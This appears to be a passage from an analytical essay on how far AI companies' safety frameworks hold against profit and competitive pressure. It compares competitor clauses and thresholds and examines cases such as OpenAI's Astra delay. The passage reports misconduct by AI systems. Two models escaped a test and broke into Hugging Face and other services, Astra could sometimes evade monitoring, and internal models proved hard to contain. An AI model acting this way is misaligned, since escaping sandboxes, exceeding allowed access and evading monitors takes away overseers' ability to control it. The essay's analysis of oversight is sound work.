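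The promise may also have postponed some of the harm without preventing it. If the projection of 1.4 million hectares is right, deforestation over the next decade could offset more than three-quarters of the 1.8 million hectares that the moratorium saved in its first decade. The comparison is rough, because the projection is disputed and the moratorium presumably saved more forest after 2016. Doubts about the pact's future could also have weakened it while it still held, because an owner who expected it to collapse would have had a reason to clear land early and wait. Obstfeld found the same problem with currencies that people expect a government to devalue.

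Still, the strict view would be right about this promise only if it had changed nothing, and it saved a great deal of forest. Delay also has value, because a forest that stands for another twenty years keeps its carbon out of the air for that time, and a later government may protect it permanently.

It is also not clear that ranking the forest above profit would have saved the moratorium. Its rule already made no exception for a good price, and the traders never asked for one. They left the pact instead. If one trader had stayed while the others left, it would have lost its tax incentives, and farmers with newly cleared land would have sold to its rivals. The ban worked because it covered nine-tenths of the market, so a single company acting alone could have protected only a small part of the forest. A promise that outranked profit would have had to bind nearly all the traders at once.

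State legislators, rather than the soy market, created most of the traders' incentive to abandon the commitment. They did so in order to break it, and they could have increased the incentive if the traders had resisted. A private commitment that withstands price competition can still fail when a government taxes companies for keeping it.

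## What AI companies' frameworks allow when profit or rivals press

The soy traders had to leave their moratorium publicly to escape its obligations. AI companies seldom need to leave their frontier safety frameworks, because the frameworks usually allow them to lower a safeguard, or proceed without a recommended one, without breaking the rules. A company's leeway depends on what must happen before it can do this, who decides whether that has happened, and what the company must then tell outsiders.

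### How Anthropic's exception widened

Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic would pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. A footnote allowed for an extreme emergency. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence. A rival's product launch would have fallen far short of this standard. Before loosening the restrictions, Anthropic would consult governments, and it would explain its decision publicly as far as possible.

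When Anthropic announced version 2.0 in October 2024, it stressed that it was keeping its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But the footnote, previously an exception for emergencies, now covered any frontier developer. Anthropic could lower its own requirements if another company passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so put the world at serious risk. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger, though Anthropic itself would judge how much they added. If it did lower its requirements, it would acknowledge how much risk AI posed overall and press the US government to regulate.

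Anthropic relaxed two other rules that it had struggled to follow. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and version 2.0 extended the time allowed between rounds from three months to six. The company also dropped a rule that its tests should leave a sixfold safety margin, after finding that its methods couldn't reliably establish one. Anthropic gave technical reasons for both changes, and the reason for the longer interval is a good one, since hurried tests can miss dangerous abilities.

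The rewrite of February 2026 made the footnote unnecessary. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone. The current version is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as the latest on 2 December. It covers four kinds of ability:

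| What the AI can do | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What it recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as those it switched on in May 2025 | Make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes an attack significantly more likely |
| Replace the rare experts needed to invent new weapons of this kind | Apply those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, which probably requires security against most state-backed hacking |
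| Sabotage the work that people rely on it for | Report on its models' abilities, its monitoring and the remaining risk | Make a strong argument that AI systems won't commit sabotage that makes a catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and search the logs for threats | Protect models even from malicious insiders, including the chief executive |

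The two columns differ most in the last row. Anthropic recommends that every company be able to stop its chief executive from misusing a model, but promises only to watch its own systems closely and work on better security. Anthropic may end up doing much of what it recommends. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### The minimum that remains

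Anthropic still promises to keep some protections against known chemical and biological weapons, including filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, controls on which trusted customers can bypass those filters, and constant testing for new jailbreaks. Nothing in the policy lets the company weaken these protections because a rival has weaker ones.

This sets a minimum for safeguards, though, and doesn't limit the risk itself. Suppose the filters stop 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a weapon, and one in 1,000 of the people who get through can then build it. Then 100,000 attempts lead to one weapon on average. If a more capable model raises that share to one in 100, the same filters allow ten. Anthropic also expects to keep meeting the stricter standard it recommends to the industry, but won't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

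The board can also change the minimum after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the board's members. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so a company that wanted to escape the promise could announce the change and act on it the same day.

### When Anthropic has to wait for its rivals, or with them

An appendix to the policy lists three situations in which competitors' conduct creates a duty for Anthropic. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

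| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, as far as it can tell | Yes, until it has matched them |
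| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The duty to wait while ahead can be expensive, but a competitor can end it. Suppose a company with the same rule is ten weeks ahead of its nearest rival and needs sixteen weeks to finish its safeguards. It waits up to ten weeks, which costs up to $200 million at $20 million a week, and may then release the model with six weeks of safeguard work left.

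Anthropic's duty to copy a competitor's better safeguard depends on how their costs compare, not on how much harm the safeguard would prevent. Anthropic would have no duty to copy a filter that cost a rival $30 million but would cost Anthropic $90 million, even if it would prevent $500 million of harm. British safety law would probably require the filter, since its cost is far smaller than its benefit. If Anthropic's cost is comparable to the rival's, Anthropic has to work on the filter but can release its model in the meantime.

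These rules leave a large gap. Suppose a rival is two months behind, and nobody outside it knows how good its safeguards are. Anthropic then has neither clear evidence of a lead nor strong evidence that every competitor is careful, so it has no duty to delay. This is probably the most common situation, because the leading American companies are rarely far apart and keep much of their safety work secret. The duty that applies when every competitor is careful also ends if even one is careless.

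If Anthropic decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its own share of the risk is small, it must still publish a comparison with its rivals, the benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report. Otherwise, only the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy must approve it. The 2024 footnote spelled out less procedure, but it was an exception to a promise, now mostly dropped, not to proceed without adequate safeguards.

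Anthropic also keeps its freedom to pause in other cases, and "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

### Deciding when a model is highly capable

A model meets the threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because of automation, with a further speed-up likely if the trend continues.

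Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the speed of progress means. If more computing power triples a model's effective scale in a year and better methods triple it again, the scale grows 9-fold (3 × 3). At double the speed, a year brings two years' progress, so the scale grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

The company has revised this definition twice since February. In April it clarified that it meant a doubling of AI progress, not of researchers' productivity. In July it excluded cases where overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It said it wanted to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and had found the threshold difficult to define. That explanation is reasonable, but the July version also makes the threshold harder to reach.

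The importance of the definition became clear within months. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. In the example above, that factor would produce about a 76-fold gain in a year instead of an 81-fold one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

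Readers have to rely on METR's judgment on this question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate concern, especially if one fears a race.

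Anthropic based its November declaration on models it expected to build. The declaration therefore leaves open whether any existing model counts as highly capable, and so whether the duties that depend on rivals have begun. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. It also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

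### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's competitor clause works in the opposite direction, by letting the company relax a duty it already has. The clause appears in version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), which sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For Critical models, it also requires such safeguards during development.

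If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the level of protection it requires for that kind of ability. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company describes four conditions. It must:

- rigorously confirm that the rival's release has changed the risk,
- conclude that lowering its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
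- publicly acknowledge the change, and
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The full framework adds that OpenAI will share information to support its claim to be more protective.

These conditions are stricter than the reactions to the clause suggested. If OpenAI doesn't know how good a rival's safeguards are, it can't confirm that the clause applies, so it has to keep its own safeguards in place. Under Anthropic's appendix, the company has no duty to delay if it lacks the same knowledge. Two companies with OpenAI's clause also couldn't keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other indefinitely, because each would have to stay more protective than the other.

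Both companies could still lower their safeguards a long way towards those of a third company. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a careless rival's block 60 per cent. OpenAI could lower its rate to 61 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether that condition holds. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, leaders accept or reject it, and the board's safety committee oversees them.

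None of the four conditions mentions lost sales, so the clause as written fits OpenAI's October 2025 rule that directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions. But a rival's release that allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards is also likely to make waiting more expensive.

Rivals can also influence the decision through a less conspicuous passage. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI doesn't have to acknowledge this publicly, as it does under the competitor clause. It could therefore decide that somewhat weaker safeguards are sufficient because similar models are already available, without formally lowering its requirements.

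The framework's strictest rule covers Critical models, such as one that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new biological threat. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, with no exception for cost. But OpenAI writes the standard for what counts as adequate, and it expects to revise the framework before any model becomes Critical.

### What OpenAI took out and put back

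The April 2025 version replaced a trial framework from December 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, and would now consider releasing high-risk models with appropriate precautions. The change was smaller than this suggests, because OpenAI (2023) had applied the old limit to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI could release a very capable model under either version if its safeguards were good enough. But the old version specified how much remaining risk was acceptable, whereas the new version's "sufficiently minimize" leaves this to judgment.

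OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the problem through its usage rules and by monitoring for misuse. But its May 2026 framework for Californian and European law covers "harmful manipulation" (OpenAI, 2026). The European code of practice requires companies to assess that risk, so the law probably restored roughly what OpenAI had voluntarily removed. OpenAI called the older framework the foundation of its approach and announced no change to the competitor clause.

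### When rivals change the definition of danger

In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other companies did. This condition is broader than OpenAI's clause because no particular rival has to release anything, and Google DeepMind did not promise to remain more careful than the least careful company.

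Meta's thresholds depend on what other tools can already do. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the risk. If a new model could guide someone through every step of making a weapon, for example, this rule would apply only if no other tool could do the same. Once a competitor's model could, Meta would be free to continue without invoking or announcing an exception. In its own framework of the same month, Microsoft also considered how much a model added to the tools people already had.

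There is good reason for this, since a model that gives criminals nothing new probably does little harm, and holding it back would protect almost nobody. But small steps can add up to a large danger. Suppose a framework calls for safeguards when a model raises a novice's chance of building a weapon by 20 percentage points, and each generation of models raises it by 5. A company that compares each model with the previous one will never reach the threshold, while one that compares them all with the tools available before the first model will reach it at the fourth generation.

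OpenAI avoids this problem in its threshold for known biological and chemical threats by comparing a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. Anthropic does something similar for new weapons, where its baseline is what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release cannot change either baseline, so these thresholds are firmer than Meta's, although both companies can still consider rivals when deciding how to respond to a model that crosses one.

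The texts compare as follows:

| Framework | What has to happen | What the company may relax | Who decides | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Risk is high across the industry, and Anthropic's own share is relatively small | The measures it recommends to the industry, but not its minimum for known weapons | Board and Trust, if the argument plays a major part | A comparison with rivals, the expected benefits and its efforts to encourage regulation |
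| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | A rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | The safeguards it requires for that kind of ability | Leadership, with advice from staff and oversight by a board committee | The change, and evidence that its safeguards are still stronger |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other companies don't adopt similar measures | Its adoption of the framework's measures | Internal safety and compliance councils | Nothing specific to this exception |
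| Meta, February 2025 | Other tools already enable the same attack | The duty to stop development | Senior managers | Nothing specific to this exception |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Existing tools already offer similar help | Its estimate of the risk, and so the safeguards it needs | Executives | Nothing specific to this exception |

### How vague wording lowers the breach cost

The competitor clauses are only a small part of what makes frameworks weak. Stelling and colleagues, who found it hard to tell whether companies had kept their commitments, worked with the research group SaferAI to assess twelve frameworks against criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and respond to risks, and who is responsible. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion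 would have scored only 52 per cent.

Companies could improve their frameworks a good deal by copying one another, but nearly half of what the researchers looked for was not in any framework. Numerical limits on acceptable risk were among the most common gaps. The scores measure written policies, not conduct, so a company with a poor framework could still be careful. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite.

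Vague wording also reduces what a company stands to lose by breaking its promise. Suppose a proven breach would cost Anthropic $100 million. To show that it had broken its duty to wait while ahead, critics would have to establish that its model was highly capable, that it had clear evidence of a lead, and that its argument for safety was weak. If they had a 70 per cent chance of establishing each point independently, they would establish all three only

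0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34 per cent

of the time. The expected breach cost would fall to about $34 million. At $20 million a week, the company would then wait less than two weeks, compared with five if everyone could recognise the breach.

Exact wording solves this problem, but it doesn't make a promise strict. In August 2025 xAI set a limit that almost anyone could check, yet a model would meet it if it was dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on a particular test.

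Anthropic's promises about procedure are the easiest to check. It has to publish risk reports every three to six months, show the full versions to at least 200 employees and get the required approvals. About once a year, an outside organisation reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. For example, the reviewer could confirm that the board and the Trust had approved a risk report without having to judge whether they should have. The chemical industry's audits had the same limit.

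## What AI companies delayed, changed or released anyway

An auditor can confirm that an AI company followed its own procedures without learning whether the procedures changed what the company did. Finding that out requires knowing what the company would have done without them, and companies rarely publish the plans they abandon. The best substitute evidence is the reasons a company gave at the time, the order of events, and cases where it treated similar models differently because of a rule. All three kinds of evidence exist for Astra, a model that OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 and released in September.

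### Astra, from July to September

In July 2026, two other OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was more advanced and still unreleased, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). They also got into four services that OpenAI did not name, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI took about a week to notice. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that OpenAI had monitoring tools that might have caught the models, but had underestimated what the models could do and hadn't used the tools on this test, according to 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

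OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and restarted that work piece by piece. It also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. The pause covered models that OpenAI meant to release, including Astra.

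On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Earlier models had reached only High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the company's responses, including pausing any work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI's framework required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the government that it planned to delay the release.

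OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run, for later versions of Astra, was still on hold, as were many smaller Astra projects. Forlini says this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and declared the safeguards good enough for release.

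OpenAI released the model two days later. A limited set of organisations got it first, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that this limit would also delay some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their own systems.

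OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it hasn't published a total. Outside experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing. Monitoring costs more over time, because it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing that the monitored models use. If a company spends $50 million a month running models in this kind of work, monitoring adds $10 million a month, or $120 million a year. That is as much as a six-week delay costs in the filter example, but the company pays it every year, and outsiders would find it hard to tell if it quietly cut back on monitoring.

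### The framework or the break-in

OpenAI has given slightly inconsistent accounts of its motives. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and Sam Altman said no single event had decided the matter. But in its post of 1 September, OpenAI said it paused training after the incident to make its training systems more secure.

The dates support the later account. If a two-week pause was over by 18 August, it must have begun by 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI's staff reached their conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August. Earlier that week, an OpenAI staff member had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". So OpenAI would probably have paused for about two weeks even if Astra had fallen well short of Critical.

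Other decisions depended more on the framework:

| What OpenAI did | When | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped models from running code or using internet tools in research systems | Straight after the incident | The incident |
| Paused some training for two weeks | Starting by 4 August | The incident |
| Monitored all training and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools | By 18 August | The incident |
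| Monitored every other use of tools by Astra | After the finding about Astra | The framework |
| Paused Astra work that fell short of the strictest security rules | From 7 August | Mostly the framework |
| Held its largest training run | Until 28 August | Unclear |
| Restricted Astra's advanced cyber abilities | From September | The framework, or Anthropic's example |

The two rows about monitoring come close to a controlled comparison, because they cover the same company, incident and weeks. OpenAI monitored Astra more closely than Sol once it thought Astra might be Critical. But Astra was also the more capable model, so OpenAI might have done this anyway. The security rules are a less clear case, because OpenAI also applied the strictest ones to all its other cyber work.

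The delay to the largest run is harder to attribute to the framework. Pachocki said some of the new protections went beyond what the framework required. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was already rewriting the framework because its models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI had expected to revise it before any model became Critical, but Astra became Critical before the revision.

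Public pressure is hard to separate from the incident that caused it. In July, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies had called for slower development, and California's Attorney General opened his investigation in August. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who told Axios that the break-in had started a broader shift in how the AI companies thought about building larger models safely, and that there was real concern among researchers. Staff alarmed by an accident can slow a company down even without a safety framework.

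The framework's main effect was probably to make the danger public. It gave OpenAI's staff a defined level to test for and a label that journalists could report. Without it, OpenAI might still have tightened security around Astra but said much less about the danger.

### What the Astra delay can't settle

Only 27 days passed between the first announcement and the release. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the original release date, so the real delay may have been shorter or longer. A company whose safety commitments yield to profit at the margin would accept a delay of a few weeks, and so would a company that ranked safety above profit. They would act differently only if the safeguards had needed much longer, such as six months.

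OpenAI had good reason to hurry, because Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's release. Yet OpenAI didn't invoke its competitor clause in its posts about Astra, and Altman wrote in August that the company would "act unilaterally" until the whole field agreed on shared standards. This counts against the view that a company will never slow down alone.

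The Astra case also counts against the worry that strict rules tempt companies to overlook danger. OpenAI's rule for Critical models was its strictest, yet the company reported the danger before it was certain. But reporting it caused fairly little disruption, since OpenAI continued smaller-scale work and released the model within a month. A high danger rating also advertises a product as powerful. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap".

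OpenAI also released Astra with a weakness that the company itself had found. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to try. The company judged the release acceptable because Astra was better than Sol at respecting limits and because it had extended its monitoring to customers' use of the model. That judgment may well have been right, but OpenAI was trading one kind of safety against another, and it alone decided that the result met its standard.

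### What Anthropic had to do and what it chose to do

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and, on the same day, switched on the stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons that its policy called for. The policy clearly played a part in adding the protections, but it didn't visibly delay the release. If Holden Karnofsky is right that the filters used in these protections needed a public goal, the policy had its effect earlier, during the months of work that made them ready.

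Anthropic still had considerable discretion, since it had just narrowed its own security standard. The policy therefore explains why the model launched with a filter, but it had much less influence on how well Anthropic protected the model from theft.

In 2026, Anthropic let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and browser. Mythos was dangerous mainly because of its skill at cyberattacks, which is not one of the four kinds of ability that Anthropic's policy covers. Anthropic therefore seems to have kept it from the public almost entirely by choice, and doing so was probably a bigger sacrifice than anything the policy had required.

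Anthropic may also have had other motives for restricting access. Doing so gave the makers of the affected software time to repair it and spared Anthropic the blame for any attacks. The company may also have expected the government to intervene, as it later did. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, and its head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". Within days the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model, citing national security.

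Anthropic's release of Mythos makes it harder to credit OpenAI's framework with the limits on Astra. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) likens the two releases. If Anthropic restricted Mythos without a rule requiring it, OpenAI might have restricted Astra without one too.

### Moonshot removes a skill

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot gave up some of the model's capability by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent.

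The score rose by 48 percentage points from one model to the next, and would have risen by 57.5 without the removal. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement and released a model that was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. The removal doesn't seem to have hurt the model's standing. By early December it led the models whose weights anyone can download, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

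Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. After that, it could no longer monitor how people used the model or withdraw it, both of which OpenAI could do with Astra. Changing what a model learns in training is one of the few safeguards that can survive such a release, though a skilled user may be able to train the missing knowledge back in.

### Releases without a safety report

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the safety report that normally accompanied its major models, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so didn't need one. The model was probably no more dangerous than others already on sale, and skipping the report probably did little harm. But the report would also have taken little time or money, so OpenAI seems to have expected to lose almost nothing by leaving it out.

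OpenAI could also argue that it had broken no promise. The commitments it and other companies made to the White House in July 2023 covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company can use a limit like this to avoid its commitments if it decides which models the limit applies to.

Missing reports are far more common in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, Moonshot among them, had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the results:

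| Safety test results | Models |
|---|---|
| Published by the time of release | 9 |
| Published later | 22 |
| No safety disclosure found at all | 813 |

The remaining 13 had some disclosure, but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model. The companies may have run tests privately, and many of these models came out before anyone expected such reports. Most of the gaps are therefore not broken promises, but they give some idea of how much a company publishes when it has promised little.

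Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index graded nine companies on the risk assessments they had carried out, not on what they had promised. The five with published frameworks received grades from C+ to D−, while the other four (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) all received an F. This fits the idea that frameworks lead companies to test more, but it is weak evidence, because companies that already tested their models had less to fear from publishing a framework. Most of the companies with frameworks are also much richer than those without.

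### Pledges withdrawn

The same index, published in July 2026, concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause when they neared specified dangers. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat in particular had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

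No company received an overall grade above C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk and that several of the seven reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that publish their models' weights. These are reasons to be careful with the grades, but readers can easily check the changes in wording.

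It is less clear how much the retreat changed what companies did. No company had paused under the old wording, so the pledges may have had little effect even before the retreat. Two months after the index stopped collecting evidence, on 3 June, OpenAI slowed work on Astra, although it was one of the four companies that had retreated. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, fears the effect is still to come. In comments quoted by the Future of Life Institute, he says he thinks companies are now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

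The same four companies abandoned their promises about military work more visibly. All of them once banned military uses of their models, and between 2024 and 2026 they all reversed the bans and sought defence partnerships. Anthropic kept two limits, on autonomous weapons and on surveillance within the United States. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use, Anthropic refused and lost the contract. This is one of the few known cases in which an AI company lost a customer by keeping a specific limit.

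But even Anthropic can't easily tell how the military uses its system within those limits. Reporters asked Dario Amodei about his company's possible role in an American strike on Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use stayed within Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision.

### Promises made to the White House

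Individual cases can mislead, because companies publicize their sacrifices but not their lapses. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 from all 16 companies that had signed. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

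The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13. The results for individual promises show which ones companies could prove they had kept:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join or set up a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
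| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Empower the teams responsible for trust and safety | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |

Wang and colleagues point out that the market already rewards companies for reporting what their models can do. A description of a model's abilities also advertises it, so companies would probably have published one without promising to. Every company got credit for the forum simply by belonging to a government-run consortium.

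Companies did worst at protecting their model weights. They scored about 17 per cent on average, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but the other five companies each scored at most two-thirds of the marks, so the average can't be above 21 per cent. A zero doesn't prove neglect, because some of these companies hardly develop models and others may have good reasons to keep good security private. Still, the pattern resembles the chemical industry's record on accidents and pollution.

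The scores can't show how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a commitment.

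### What happens after outsiders find a problem

If the enforcement view is right, outside testing will change little when nobody can make a company act on the results. Stephen Casper and three co-authors tested this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 evaluations of advanced models by government institutes, universities and testing organisations, and picked out 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk. For each finding, they looked for a public statement in which the company credited it and described a specific and proportionate remedy, such as a new safeguard.

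The researchers found none for 154 of the findings, or 86 per cent. They traced some effect on government policy for 40 of 211 findings in a slightly wider group, and only one of those 40 led to binding action.

Companies probably fixed more than this. A company can repair a flaw without announcing it or saying who found it, and the study would count that as no response. For the other 25 findings, the company itself named the outside finding as the reason for the change, which is better evidence that testing made a difference than most of what companies publish. So testing can lead companies to make changes without enforcement, though outsiders can confirm this for only about one serious finding in seven.

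METR's work with Anthropic shows what deeper access can add. On 20 October 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions when the stakes are high. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from this was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of its safeguards and training.

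If METR is right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is no evidence that the safeguards work. A company whose models can't yet do much damage will have a good record whether or not it keeps its promises. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic was more open than the law required in letting METR see those examples and publish its criticism, but METR had no power to order a change.

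### Models that stay inside

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

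OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and did so six days later. Both companies were giving up revenue, at least for a while. But their staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, which would cost much less than not using them at all.

Suppose a model would earn its developer $20 million a week from customers and save it $30 million a week by speeding up research. If the developer's promise covers only releases, the developer can keep the promise by not releasing the model. It would lose the $20 million but still get the $30 million, which is most of the model's value, and it could use the model to help build a more capable successor.

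Internal use is even harder for outsiders to check than releases. The Future of Life Institute's index found that only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to internal use, and it reported that the testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. OpenAI has since required Astra to pass an internal behaviour check before staff can use it, and Anthropic has its experimental 14-day wait.

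Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The July break-in supports this, since it happened during an internal test and involved two models, one of which OpenAI had not released.
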